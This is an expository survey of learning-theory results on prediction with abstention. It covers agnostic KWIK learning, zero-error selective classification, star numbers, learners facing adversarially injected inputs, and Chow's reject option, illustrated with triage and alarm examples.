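With numerical outputs, a hypothesis class may be slightly wrong on every input instead of badly wrong on a few. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) extend the KWIK framework to this case in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*. *Agnostic* means that the learner doesn't assume its class contains the true function.

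A simple argument shows what accuracy such a learner can promise. Suppose some function in a finite class H is within D of the true function on every input, and the learner observes the true outputs without noise. The enumeration algorithm then needs only two changes:

1. The learner keeps every hypothesis that has been within D of all the observed outputs.
2. If the surviving hypotheses give outputs for the new input that span at most 2D, it predicts the midpoint.
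3. If they span more than 2D, it abstains. The observed output can't be within D of both the highest and the lowest value, so at least one hypothesis drops out.

The learner still abstains at most |H| − 1 times. The good approximation is never eliminated. It is within D of the midpoint the learner predicts and within D of the truth, so every prediction is within 2D of the truth.

No learner can promise accuracy finer than 2D for every class, even if the class contains only two functions. Suppose H contains the constant functions −D and D, and there are infinitely many inputs. Each time the learner abstains, it observes 0, which is compatible with both functions. The output for the next input could still be anything from −2D to 2D, so a learner that promised finer accuracy would have to abstain on every new input.

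Infinite classes can lose their KWIK bounds altogether. For linear functions, an approximation error acts like the rounding discussed earlier, so the learner may have to abstain any number of times even with a single unknown weight, if that weight is unbounded. The error also grows when the learner combines stored inputs. If it predicts the output for (0, 1) from those for (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), it may be wrong by up to 201D. Repeating the observations would average out noise but would not reduce this error.

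Szita and Szepesvári found that learning can be substantially slower in their agnostic KWIK framework than in the standard one, even for simple problems. They also proved that an efficient agnostic KWIK learner still yields an efficient reinforcement-learning algorithm, so an agent doesn't need a perfect model class to explore efficiently.

A related condition applies to active learning, in which the learner chooses which labels to request. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) gives an algorithm whose guarantee holds only if the class's approximation error κ is no larger than the target accuracy ε. Otherwise, an error of size κ remains. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) states the same condition and notes that an algorithm by Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy does not need it but is computationally inefficient. These guarantees limit average error, so they permit individual mistakes.

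### Checking the assumption

The learner needs l or D in advance, just as the original KWIK learner needs an H that contains the truth. A hospital that sets l = 2 when there are three exceptions has the same problem as one that wrongly sets l = 0.

Labels can show that an assumption is false but can't confirm it for inputs still to come. The hospital could check its program by picking a random 1% of the patients the program would leave in the waiting room and sending them to a doctor. This is coin learning again, with the program's error rate as the unknown probability. About 3,000 checks without an error would show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below one in 1,000, as long as patients keep coming from the same population. A rate just below that could still mean almost 1,000 mistakes over a million patients. If the program is wrong about only one patient, the check has a 99%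 chance of missing that patient.

*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK learning as the case in which a mistake has infinite cost, then drops the assumption that some hypothesis is always right and only bounds regret. A designer who wants to guarantee zero mistakes has to justify that assumption without relying on the learner's record. For the lamp with n switches, an electrician can inspect the wiring and confirm that the lamp depends only on whether an odd number of connected switches are up. A hospital has no comparable way to confirm that one cutoff will be right for every future patient.

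## Do random inputs make zero mistakes affordable for infinite classes?

With yes-or-no labels and an infinite hypothesis class, an adversary can force endless abstentions from a learner that must never be wrong. Suppose instead that the inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, every label is correct, and some hypothesis in the class is exactly right. The learner then needs very few abstentions for some infinite classes, but still has to abstain on almost every input for others, including some very simple ones.

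### Zero error and coverage

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010) studies the same kind of learner as Rivest and Sloan did, one that sees m random labelled examples and must then never be wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener measured the learner's usefulness by its *coverage*, the probability that it answers a new input from the same distribution instead of abstaining. Their general theory assumes that the loss from an error has a maximum, but a learner that makes no errors doesn't need that assumption.

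Their strategy is the enumeration algorithm applied to a fixed set of examples. No other strategy that is certain to avoid errors has higher coverage. Suppose another strategy answers "urgent" for an input on which two surviving hypotheses disagree. One of them labels the input "not urgent", and it may be the true rule. The distribution may also give positive probability to drawing the same examples followed by this input. If both are so, the other strategy errs with positive probability, so it is not certain to avoid errors.

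For a finite class, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner abstains on at most a fraction

(1/m)(n ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

of new inputs, where n is the number of hypotheses or the number of possible inputs, whichever is smaller. The triage problem with scores from 1 to 7 has n = 7. With δ = 0.05, about 785 examples are enough to bring abstentions down to 1%, while Rivest and Sloan's argument required about 4,060.

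This bound is useless if both numbers are infinite, and El-Yaniv and Wiener found an infinite class for which no bound is possible. The hypotheses are straight lines in the plane, and the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, one containing the positive cases and the other the negative cases. Many lines pass between the arcs and classify every point correctly. But for any point that isn't among the examples, another line cuts it off from the rest of its arc and still fits every example, so the learner has to abstain on every new point, however many examples it has seen. Balsubramani suggests that the problem comes from using straight lines for data with a curved shape.

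### Why thresholds need only 28 abstentions in a million rounds

Now suppose a triage score can be any number between 0 and 1. This class of thresholds is also infinite, but the learner can infer much more from each label. If a patient with a score of 0.4 is not urgent, neither is anyone with a lower score. The learner abstains only between the highest score it knows to be non-urgent and the lowest it knows to be urgent. This gap shrinks quickly when patients arrive at random.

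The star number s, the length of the longest list on which each input could be the only exception, measures this difference between classes. A short argument turns it into a limit on abstentions when the learner starts with no examples and learns as it goes:

1. Consider the first t inputs. Call an input *open* if the labels of the other t − 1 do not settle its own label. The learner abstains in round t exactly when the last input is open.
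2. For each open input, some hypothesis agrees with the true rule on all the others and differs from it on this one. The open inputs therefore form a star around the true rule, so there are at most s of them.
3. Because the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, they are equally likely to arrive in any order. The last one is open with probability at most s/t.
4. Over T rounds, the expected number of abstentions is therefore at most s(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T), which is at most s(ln T + 1).

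For thresholds, s is 2, because only the two patients closest to the cutoff, one on each side, can be open. The learner may abstain in both of the first two rounds, and it abstains with probability at most 2/t in each later round t. The expected number of abstentions is therefore less than 28 in a million rounds and less than 42 in a billion.

Hanneke (2015) gives essentially this argument in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, but he counts the fewest examples that leave the same version space as the whole sample, rather than open inputs. This number never exceeds s. He also proves a version that doesn't rely on averages, in which the chance of abstaining after m examples is at most (21s + 16 ln(3/δ))/m with probability at least 1 − δ.

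The same procedure is a well-known active learning method in which the learner requests only the labels it can't deduce. The learner can therefore label a million patients correctly by requesting about 28 labels.

Hanneke and Yang (2014) worked out the star numbers of several classes in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*. The table lists these with the limits that the argument above gives for a million rounds.

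| Class on [0, 1] | Star number | Limit on expected abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 2 | 28 |
| Intervals at least 0.1 wide | 20 to 22 | about 257 |
| Intervals at least 0.001 wide | 2,000 to 2,002 | about 14,400 |
| All intervals | infinite | none |

The star number is also infinite for rectangles and for linear separators in two or more dimensions. It is at least the VC dimension, but it can be infinite even when the VC dimension is small.

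Hanneke and Yang found the same divide when they counted the labels an active learner needs to bring its error rate below ε. If s is finite, this number grows at most in proportion to s ln(1/ε). If s is infinite, it grows at least in proportion to 1/ε in the worst case, so the learner gains little from choosing which labels to request.

No general limit on abstentions is possible when s is infinite. For any number of rounds T, there is a star with far more than T inputs. If the distribution draws uniformly from these inputs, almost every input drawn is new, and each new one could be the exception.

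Random inputs can therefore reverse the order of difficulty. Against an adversary, a learner that always has to predict makes at most one mistake on singletons but can make endless mistakes on thresholds. With random inputs and no mistakes allowed, the learner rarely has to abstain on thresholds. Singletons become the harder class, because a pharmacy with an endless supply of different batches still has to test each one until it finds the contaminated batch. Every infinite class with a finite Littlestone dimension has the same difficulty, since its star number is always infinite.

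As with Rivest and Sloan's program, a mistaken assumption about the distribution can lead to extra referrals but not to errors.

### The alarm that nobody could foresee

Intervals have a VC dimension of only 2, but they show how little a low VC dimension guarantees. Suppose a sensor gives readings spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an alarm should sound only if the reading falls within a certain band. Let the band cover one millionth of the range, and let there be a million rounds.

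A program that never sounds the alarm is wrong on one reading in a million. That makes it an excellent classifier by the usual standards of learning theory, but there is a 63% chance that at least one reading in the run falls in the band. A low error rate is not enough if a single missed alarm destroys the factory.

The learner could try abstaining on some readings. To make its task easier, suppose it knows that the band is one of a million equal sections of the range. Once it has seen a safe reading in a section, it can answer "no alarm" there. In a million rounds, readings fall in about 632,000 different sections.

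Until a reading falls in the band, every label is "no alarm" and the learner cannot tell where the band is. Each time it answers "no alarm" in a new section, it has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. To keep its total chance of a mistake below 1%, it can give such answers at most 10,000 times on average. If no reading needs an alarm, it must therefore abstain more than 600,000 times on average, on nearly every reading in a new section.

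So the trouble doesn't come from demanding absolute certainty. Even a learner that accepts a 1% chance of failure saves almost nothing.

Plaut and colleagues proved a stronger result for learners that can ask a mentor who is always right what to do. In their setting too, the inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1] and the mentor's rule is an interval. A single mistake by the learner causes a catastrophe. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the worst-case probability of catastrophe approaches 1.

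Their proof chooses the width of the band to suit the number of questions. Let the learner ask at most g questions in T rounds:

1. Divide the range into f = √((g + 1)T) equal sections, and pick one at random as the band. For large T, there are then far more sections than questions, but far fewer sections than rounds.
2. The learner asks about a reading in the band with probability at most g/f, because its questions about other sections only rule those sections out.
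3. Some reading almost certainly falls in the band, since each section receives many readings.
4. If the learner never asked about the band, it has to guess. If it answers "no alarm" in every section it hasn't asked about, it misses the alarm. If it answers "alarm" in one of them, it is almost certainly wrong, because the band is equally likely to be any of the others.

With 1,000 questions in a million rounds, there are about 31,600 sections, and the learner has at least about a 97% chance of making a mistake. With a million questions in a trillion rounds, the chance is at least 99.9%.

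The result also covers *smoothed* inputs, for which an adversary chooses each input's distribution but can't concentrate it too heavily on any small region. Evenly spread inputs are the mildest case. Plaut and colleagues point out that smoothed inputs and a finite VC dimension are enough for sublinear regret. These conditions therefore make the average error small, but they don't let a learner with only occasional help avoid every ruinous mistake. Plaut and colleagues get around this result only by adding an assumption about how similar inputs are related.

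### When the distribution helps

An infinite star number rules out a guarantee that holds for every distribution and every true rule, but particular cases can be much easier. Suppose the alarm band covers 1% of the readings. The learner abstains until the first alarm, which takes about 100 rounds on average. After that, only four readings can be open, one on each side of each end of the band. Over a million rounds, the learner is expected to abstain about 137 times.

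The learner can achieve this without knowing the width of the band. But it can't tell in advance whether it will, because it would also see a long run of safe readings if the band were tiny.

El-Yaniv and Wiener proved a similar result for linear separators when the inputs come from a mixture of finitely many Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. With m examples and d measurements per input, the number of examples that determine the version space is at most on the order of (ln m)^d/δ, with probability at least 1 − δ. Coverage therefore approaches 100% as m grows. The bound is mainly useful for small d. With a million examples and six measurements, (ln m)^d is about seven million, so the bound exceeds the number of examples unless the hidden constant is small.

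They also found a fast way to run the strategy without listing the infinitely many separators. The learner adds each new patient to the examples as "urgent" and checks whether any linear separator fits all the labels. It then repeats the check with "not urgent". If both labels are possible, it abstains, and if only one is, it gives that label.

### What coverage means when labels are noisy

If some labels are wrong, the learner can no longer discard a hypothesis after one disagreement. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015), in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, therefore set a weaker goal. Whenever the learner answers, it must agree with the hypothesis in the class that has the lowest true error rate.

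Their learner finds the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the examples, and keeps every hypothesis whose error rate on them is at most 2σ higher, where

σ = 2√((2d ln(2em/d) + ln(8/δ))/m)

and d is now the VC dimension. It answers only when all the hypotheses it has kept agree. With high probability, the error rate of every hypothesis on the examples is within σ of its true error rate. The best hypothesis can then look at most 2σ worse than the apparent winner, so the learner keeps it.

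This caution greatly reduces coverage. Suppose a threshold is the best rule for triage, but a random 10% of the labels are wrong. With a million examples and δ = 0.05, the learner keeps every cutoff whose error rate is within about 2.4 percentage points of the lowest. Moving the best cutoff past 1% of patients raises the error rate by 0.8 points, so the learner keeps cutoffs up to about 3% of patients away from the best one on either side. It therefore abstains on roughly 6% of patients, compared with about two in a million when all the labels are correct.

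How fast abstentions fall depends on the *disagreement coefficient*, which measures how large the region is where hypotheses close to the best one disagree, relative to their distance from it. For thresholds it is 2 under any distribution. In favourable cases, Wiener and El-Yaniv's bound on the share of abstentions falls roughly as 1/√m, where m is the number of examples, so halving the bound takes about four times as many. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) introduces an improved learner and proves that abstentions can fall fast exactly when the coefficient is bounded.

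A learner that matches the best hypothesis can still be wrong, however high its coverage. If the best cutoff mislabels 10% of patients, the learner gets about 10% of its answers wrong too. Abstaining can't prevent these mistakes, because they happen where all the surviving hypotheses agree.

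## What if an adversary inserts inputs among random ones?

When a program reaches a branch and the processor doesn't yet know which path the program will take, the processor can wait until it knows, or it can guess and start work on one path. Engineers call this guessing speculative execution. It saves time unless the guess is wrong, in which case the processor has wasted the work.

Blanchard and colleagues use a processor's guesses at forks in a program as an example of a problem between random and adversarial inputs. The forks in ordinary programs resemble random draws from a fixed distribution, but a hostile program can mix in forks designed to cause wrong guesses. A processor that waits at a hostile fork loses no time compared with one that never guesses, but waiting at an ordinary fork gives up the time a right guess would have saved.

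### Clean and injected inputs

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, introduced the model. An adversary first fixes a distribution and a true rule from H, and each round then goes as follows:

1. The adversary decides whether to inject an input of its own choice, before it knows what the random draw would be.
2. If it does not, the input is a fresh draw from the distribution, and the round is *clean*.
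3. The learner sees the input, but not where it came from, and answers with a label or ⊥.
4. The learner sees the correct label, even if the adversary chose the input.

Every mistake counts, on clean and injected inputs alike, but an abstention counts only if the input was clean. The adversary may inject any number of inputs. The learner can track how many mistakes it has made, but it never finds out how many of its abstentions counted.

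If the star number s is finite, injected inputs do no harm to a learner that never guesses. Their labels are correct, so they can only shrink the disagreement region. The earlier argument about open inputs still applies to the clean inputs, so the learner abstains on at most s(ln T + 1) of them in expectation. It doesn't need to know the distribution.

The alarm that should sound only within a band of readings has an infinite star number, and a cautious learner may have to abstain on most readings. Goel and colleagues describe a simple rule that does far better by risking a mistake. The learner looks at the nearest earlier reading on each side of the new one. If a side has no earlier readings, the learner treats it as safe. If both sides have the same label, it gives that label, and otherwise it abstains.

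This learner makes at most one mistake, on the first reading inside the band. After that, it abstains on a clean reading only if that reading is closer to one end of the band than every earlier clean reading on the same side of that end. At most four of the clean readings seen so far can be the closest on their side of an end, so the expected number of clean abstentions in a million rounds is below 54, however narrow the band is and whatever the adversary injects.

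But the one mistake is a missed alarm. The same rule would be much safer if the band were the safe range and every reading outside it were dangerous. The learner would then call every reading dangerous until the first safe one, and its only mistake would be a false alarm.

### Shattering probabilities

The rule for the alarm works because the readings lie on a line. For other classes with a finite VC dimension d, Goel and colleagues assume the learner knows the clean distribution. Their learner uses the *shattering probability* ρₖ(V), the probability that the version space V shatters k independent draws from that distribution. ρ₁(V) is the probability that a clean input falls in the disagreement region, and ρₖ(V) is zero when k is greater than d.

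Suppose the alarm's readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At the start, the possible bands shatter any two readings but no three, so ρ₁ and ρ₂ are both 1 and ρ₃ is 0. Now a reading of 0.1 arrives:

- If it needs an alarm, the band contains 0.1. Two further readings are then shattered only if they lie on opposite sides of 0.1, because a band that reaches the farther of two readings on one side also contains the nearer one. ρ₂ falls to 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.
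- If it needs no alarm, the band lies entirely on one side of 0.1. Two further readings are then shattered only if they lie on the same side, so ρ₂ falls to 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82.

The learner answers "no alarm". If this is right, it learns little, but if this is wrong, it rules out most of the ways two readings could still surprise it.

The original learner follows one shattering probability at a time, starting with k = d:

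1. It calculates what ρₖ would become under each label of the new input.
2. If both values are at least 60% of the current ρₖ, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the label with the larger value.
3. When ρₖ has fallen to T^(−k), it moves down to k − 1. At k = 1, it answers only outside the disagreement region.

Each mistake cuts ρₖ to less than 60% of its previous value, so the learner can make about 2k ln T mistakes at level k before it moves on. Over all the levels, this adds up to about d² ln T mistakes. The expected number of clean abstentions is at most 6d.

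### One potential for all levels

The factor d² arises because the learner starts a new allowance of mistakes at each level. In November 2026, Blanchard and colleagues removed the levels by combining all the shattering probabilities into one number, the *weighted shattering potential*:

Θ(V) = ρ₀ + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + β^d ρ_d.

Here ρ₀ is 1 as long as V contains at least one hypothesis, and β is a positive number the designer chooses. For each new input, the learner calculates P₀ and P₁, the values the potential would have if the label were 0 or 1, respectively. If both are above three quarters of the current potential, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value. It updates the version space only after a mistake.

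The limit on mistakes follows in four steps:

1. No probability exceeds 1, so the potential starts at 1 + β + … + β^d or less, which is at most (1 + β)^d.
2. The true rule always stays in the version space, so the potential never falls below 1.
3. The learner answers only if the smaller of P₀ and P₁ is at most three quarters of the current potential. It gives the label with the larger value, so a mistake leaves it with the smaller one.
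4. After M mistakes, the potential is at most (3/4)^M (1 + β)^d. This must still be at least 1, so M is at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3).

The argument for abstentions shows that a clean input rarely leaves both P₀ and P₁ large:

1. Take the new input x and k further draws. If the version space shatters the draws when x has label 0 and also when x has label 1, it shatters x and the draws together.
2. P₀ + P₁ is therefore at most Θ + E, where E adds up, with weight β^k for each k, the probability that the version space shatters x together with k draws.
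3. When the learner abstains, P₀ + P₁ is more than 1.5Θ, so E is more than Θ/2.
4. If x is clean, then x and the k draws are simply k + 1 draws from the clean distribution. The average of E is therefore ρ₁ + βρ₂ + … + β^(d−1)ρ_d. This is the potential without its first term, divided by β, so it is at most Θ/β.
5. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most Θ/β exceeds Θ/2 with probability at most 2/β. Over T rounds, the expected number of clean abstentions is therefore at most 2T/β.

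With d = 10 and T = β = 1,000,000, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes in any run and at most 2 clean abstentions on average. The older learner's bounds are roughly 1,400 mistakes and 60 clean abstentions.

A larger β reduces abstentions but increases mistakes. If β is a billion, the limits are 720 mistakes and 0.002 clean abstentions. But the designer can't use a small β to rule out mistakes. The limit on mistakes falls below one only when β is less than about 0.03, and the limit on clean abstentions is then more than 60 per round, which is no limit. A better proof would not help, because the alarm can force a cautious learner to abstain on most readings, even one that knows their distribution.

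On the alarm problem with β at a million, the new learner answers "no alarm" to every reading until the first one inside the band (except for a tie at exactly 0.5). It then locates the ends of the band mostly by guessing, and abstains only when it has narrowed an end down to a gap containing less than a millionth of the readings. Its bounds are 96 mistakes and 2 clean abstentions, while the simple rule makes at most one mistake and has an expected number of clean abstentions below 54. The simple rule is therefore better if a mistake is much worse than a referral, even though the new learner's bounds are optimal for VC classes as a whole.

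The count of mistakes includes those on inserted inputs, and the adversary can choose inputs on which a mistake would do as much harm as possible. A wrong guess in speculative execution only wastes some work, but in a hospital the adversary could insert only cases in which a wrong answer would kill the patient.

### Learning from a contaminated history

A designer rarely knows the clean distribution exactly. Without it, the learner has only its own history, where nothing marks which inputs were injected.

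An obvious substitute for ρₖ is an estimate from the history. For each subset of k past inputs, the learner ignores those inputs' labels and checks whether the hypotheses that fit the remaining labels could still label the subset in every way. The estimate is the share of subsets that pass this test. Blanchard and colleagues show that an adversary can ruin it by injecting many copies of an input whose label the learner has already seen. If the learner ignores one copy's label, the other copies still reveal it, so subsets containing a copy fail the test. The share therefore falls towards zero, although the learner has found out nothing new.

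Goel and colleagues avoided such estimates for classes of VC dimension 1 and for rectangles. Suppose a machine is safe to run when its temperature and its pressure each lie within some range. The learner keeps track of the smallest box that contains all the safe cases so far. It answers "unsafe" until it has seen a safe case, and after that it handles each new case like this:

1. If all the surviving rules agree, it gives their answer.
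2. If they disagree, it counts the earlier cases with a temperature or pressure between the edge of the box and the new case's value.
3. If there are at least r of them, it answers "unsafe". Otherwise it abstains.

If "unsafe" is wrong in step 3, the box grows to include the values that supported the answer. Each earlier case can support a wrong answer at most once for temperature and once for pressure, so the learner makes at most 2T/r + 1 mistakes in T rounds. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrected some details of the proof and showed that the expected number of clean abstentions is about 4(r + 1) ln T. With a million rounds and r = 269, the limits are about 7,400 mistakes and 15,000 clean abstentions.

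All these mistakes are false alarms. The learner answers "safe" only when every surviving rule classifies the case as safe, so it never runs a dangerous machine, as long as the safe cases form a box.

### The price of not knowing the distribution

In February 2026, Edelman and Goel proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that a learner that doesn't know the clean distribution must do much worse, even for some classes of VC dimension 1. Their proof uses a hidden path through a tree. Suppose the contamination in a drug came from one of the manufacturer's suppliers, which got it from one of its own suppliers, and so on. Each hypothesis is a possible route, and a firm is labeled positive if it lies on the true route.

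Suppose each firm has 1,000 suppliers, and a million rounds are divided into 1,000 blocks. Each block moves one step further along the route to another contaminated firm, and the learner sees random suppliers of that firm. Exactly one of the firm's 1,000 suppliers is contaminated. One block, picked at random, comes from the clean distribution, and the adversary injects the others. The learner sees the same inputs whichever block is clean.

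When a new supplier appears before the learner has seen the block's contaminated one, an abstention counts with probability 1/1,000 and an answer is wrong with probability at least 1/1,000. A block contains about 430 such suppliers on average, so it adds at least about 0.43 expected mistakes and clean abstentions, which brings the total over the run to at least about 430. A learner that knew the clean distribution could use the weighted potential to keep to at most 48 mistakes and 2 expected clean abstentions. In general, the unavoidable total grows in proportion to √T.

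Edelman and Goel also found a new way to learn from a contaminated history. They look for *robust witnesses*, small sets of earlier examples that settle the label of another input, even if the adversary adds more correctly labelled inputs. The learner scores how much remains uncertain about every small set in its history and adds up the scores. It answers only if a mistake would reduce the total by a fixed amount. The total can grow by only a limited amount each round, which limits the number of mistakes.

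For rules that divide the plane with a straight line, a witness records which of two earlier points lies further in the direction perpendicular to the line. Mistakes and clean abstentions together then grow roughly as T^(2/3), or 10,000 in a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. Blum and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can defeat any learner of such lines that may not abstain by adding correctly labelled examples. But the attacker needs many examples to spoil one clean input, and a learner loses little overall if it abstains on those examples or labels them correctly.

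These witnesses exist only for some classes. In the same month, Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first method for every class of finite VC dimension, which they called AbstainBoost. It has two parts:

1. For every possible small set of rounds, AbstainBoost creates a weak learner that treats those rounds as the clean ones and estimates the shattering probabilities from them. At least one weak learner has picked only clean rounds, and it makes few mistakes.
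2. AbstainBoost then combines the weak learners' answers. It ignores the first answers of each one, so that only those that answer often have a say. A weak learner that answers often but rarely errs must be right most of the time, so a majority vote works well. If too few of them answer, AbstainBoost abstains.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the algorithm makes on the order of T^(3a) mistakes and d²T^(1−a) clean abstentions, for any a between 0 and 1/3. When a is 1/4, both grow as T^(3/4). Nobody could run the algorithm as described, because there are about 10^442 ways to pick just 100 rounds out of a million.

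### The tight trade-off

Blanchard and colleagues closed the gap between these results in November. Their learner applies the weighted potential directly to the history. It finds sets of past inputs that would still be shattered if the learner dropped their labels and kept all the others. Each such set of k inputs adds β^k to the potential, with β now well below 1. The learner doesn't divide by the number of sets, so copies of an old input can no longer dilute the result.

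Each new input can increase this potential by a factor of at most 1 + β, while each mistake still multiplies it by three quarters or less. The potential never falls below 1, so the learner can keep making mistakes only as often as new inputs make up for these decreases. With d = 1, a million rounds and β = 0.001, the learner makes at most 3,462 mistakes.

The bound on clean abstentions comes from counting the clean inputs that would each make the learner abstain if moved to the end. Any history has at most about 2d/β of them. Clean inputs are equally likely to arrive in any order, so the i-th one is among these with probability at most about 2d/(βi). Summing these bounds gives about 14,500 expected clean abstentions in the same example. Blanchard and colleagues remove a logarithmic factor from the general bound by giving older inputs more weight, so that the learner settles old uncertainties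 first.

For any α with 0 ≤ α < 1, the designer can choose β so that the learner makes on the order of T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) clean abstentions. A lower bound shows that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor for every class of VC dimension d. The table gives both quantities for d = 1 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, without constants and logarithms.

| α | Mistakes | Clean abstentions, tight trade-off | Clean abstentions, AbstainBoost |
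|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1/4 | 32 | 31,623 | 316,228 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 3/4 | 31,623 | 32 | 31,623 |

The first row matters most if a mistake can be ruinous, and Yu and Blanchard's lower bound gives explicit constants for it. For some class of VC dimension 1, any learner faces an adversary that forces either at least 1/32 expected mistakes or at least T/2 expected abstentions on clean inputs over T rounds. In a million rounds against that adversary, a learner with fewer than 1/32 expected mistakes must therefore abstain on at least half a million clean inputs on average.

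At this end of the trade-off, the adversary hardly needs to inject anything, because the pharmacy with an endless supply of different batches already has to test nearly all of them when they arrive at random. The lower bound also applies only to the worst class. Triage by a single cutoff, for example, can still be learned with no mistakes and fewer than 28 expected abstentions on clean inputs.

The new learner is no more practical than AbstainBoost. With d = 10 and a million past inputs, it would have to check more than 10^53 sets of ten inputs. Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists.

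### Adaptive adversaries, hidden labels and noise

The tight trade-off assumes an *oblivious* adversary, which chooses all its injected inputs before the run. An *adaptive* adversary can react to the learner's answers and to the clean inputs so far. The limits for a learner that knows the clean distribution hold against both. For a learner that doesn't know it, the proof has to shuffle the clean inputs, which also changes any injected inputs that depend on earlier clean ones.

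Blanchard and colleagues extend Yu and Blanchard's approach to adaptive adversaries, but only for classes with a finite *reduction dimension*, meaning that fixing a limited number of labels can produce only polynomially many subclasses on any set of inputs. Linear separators qualify, and with p measurements per input, their bounds over T rounds are on the order of T^α + p⁵ log⁵ T mistakes and p⁵T^(1−α) log⁵ T clean abstentions. For p = 2 and a million rounds, p⁵ log⁵ T is about 16 million, which exceeds the number of rounds, so the bounds are informative only in much longer runs. Nobody knows whether every class of finite VC dimension can be learned against an adaptive adversary.

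In this model, a learner loses surprisingly little when the label is hidden after it abstains. The learner that uses the known distribution needs labels only after mistakes, and it always sees those labels because it makes mistakes only when it answers. For an unknown distribution, Yu and Blanchard adapted AbstainBoost to hidden labels. Blanchard and colleagues then matched the tight trade-off up to constant factors, apart from an extra term of order d log³ T in the number of abstentions on clean inputs. Their learner restarts its version space at regular intervals and stores every input without its label. If it stored only the inputs whose labels it had seen, its decisions would determine the sample, and the clean inputs in the sample would no longer be in random order.

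These learners can handle hidden labels because they get the information they need from their mistakes. If even one mistake is unacceptable, hidden labels remain a serious obstacle because the learner can never shrink its version space.

Noisy labels are harder, and so far the theory covers only a simple case. Heinzler studied thresholds when the clean distribution is known and each label is wrong with the same probability η, below one half. The adversary may inject only inputs that the clean distribution could also produce. The learner abstains throughout the disagreement region and collects labels from its middle third. When it has enough labels, it discards the cutoffs that did clearly worse than the best one and starts again on the smaller region.

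Heinzler counts only mistakes beyond those of the true cutoff, and proves that the learner makes at most one such mistake on average. The bound on clean abstentions grows as log² T. With a million rounds and 10% of the labels wrong, the bound is about 28,000, a thousand times what it is when the labels are correct. If the noise comes from clerical errors, the learner's answers are almost always right, but if patients with the same score really do differ, the learner shares the true cutoff's mistakes.

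## How does a fixed price for abstaining stop regret from growing with time?

A hospital that doesn't trust any triage protocol to always be right can still ask for a program that does almost as well as the best protocol. If the program has to answer every time, its regret over T rounds may grow in proportion to √T. If it can also refer patients, and each referral counts as a fixed loss just below the average loss from tossing a coin, its expected regret has a limit that doesn't depend on T.

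### Chow's reject option

The scheme that assigns a loss of 1 to a mistake and a fixed loss c to an abstention comes from the reject option, a model that Chow published in 1970.

Suppose a program knew the probability q that a patient is urgent. Its average loss would be q if it answered "not urgent" and 1 − q if it answered "urgent", so it should abstain when both exceed c. With c = 0.1, it would refer every patient whose probability of being urgent is between 10% and 90%. If c were one half or more, abstaining would never help, because one of the two answers always has an average loss of at most one half.

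Neu and Zhivotovskiy applied this model to online learning, where the learner isn't given the probabilities and an adversary may choose the labels. In every round, N experts each answer "urgent" or "not urgent", and any of them may be wrong. Only the learner can abstain, and it receives the true label even when it abstains.

### The algorithm

The learner starts by giving every expert a weight of 1. In each round, it does the following:

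1. It calculates p, the share of the total weight that belongs to experts who answer "urgent".
2. It abstains with probability 2·min(p, 1 − p). Otherwise it gives the answer with more weight behind it.
3. It sees the true label and multiplies the weight of every expert that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is the learning rate.

If ten protocols have equal weights and eight of them answer "urgent", the learner refers the patient with probability 40% and otherwise answers "urgent". The probability of abstaining is zero when the experts all agree and rises to 100% when their weight is evenly split. With more than two labels, the learner also abstains whenever no label has more than half of the weight.

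The learner still has to randomize, as it does without abstention. Neu and Zhivotovskiy show that an adversary that can predict the learner's responses can force a regret of at least cT/2, or 50,000 in a million rounds with c = 0.1. Whenever the learner abstains, the adversary gives the same label, so an expert that always predicts that label loses nothing in those rounds.

### The proof

Let r be the share of the weight held by experts who are wrong in a given round. If r is at most one half, the learner's answer would be right, so it loses only when it abstains, and its expected loss is 2cr. If r is larger, its answer would be wrong, and its expected loss is 1 − 2(1 − c)(1 − r).

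The proof compares this loss with the *mix loss*, a measure of how much weight the experts lose in the round:

m = −(1/η) ln(1 − r(1 − e^(−η))).

The argument has four steps:

1. The total weight starts at N. Each round multiplies it by 1 − r(1 − e^(−η)), which equals e^(−ηm). The final total is therefore N times e^(−η × the sum of the mix losses).
2. If the best expert makes L mistakes, its own weight is still e^(−ηL), and the total can't be smaller than that. The mix losses therefore add up to at most L + ln N/η.
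3. With η = 1 − 2c, the learner's expected loss never exceeds the mix loss. Plotted against r, both go from 0 to 1. The expected loss consists of two straight lines, while the mix loss is a convex curve and lies above its tangents. It is therefore enough to compare the slopes at the two ends, which requires (1 − e^(−η))/η ≥ 2c and (e^η − 1)/η ≤ 2(1 − c). The right-hand sides are 1 − η and 1 + η, and both inequalities hold for every η between 0 and 1.
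4. The learner's expected loss is therefore at most L + ln N/(1 − 2c), so its expected regret is at most ln N/(1 − 2c).

With 1,000 experts, the limit is about 8.6 for c = 0.1 and about 345 for c = 0.49, however long the run.

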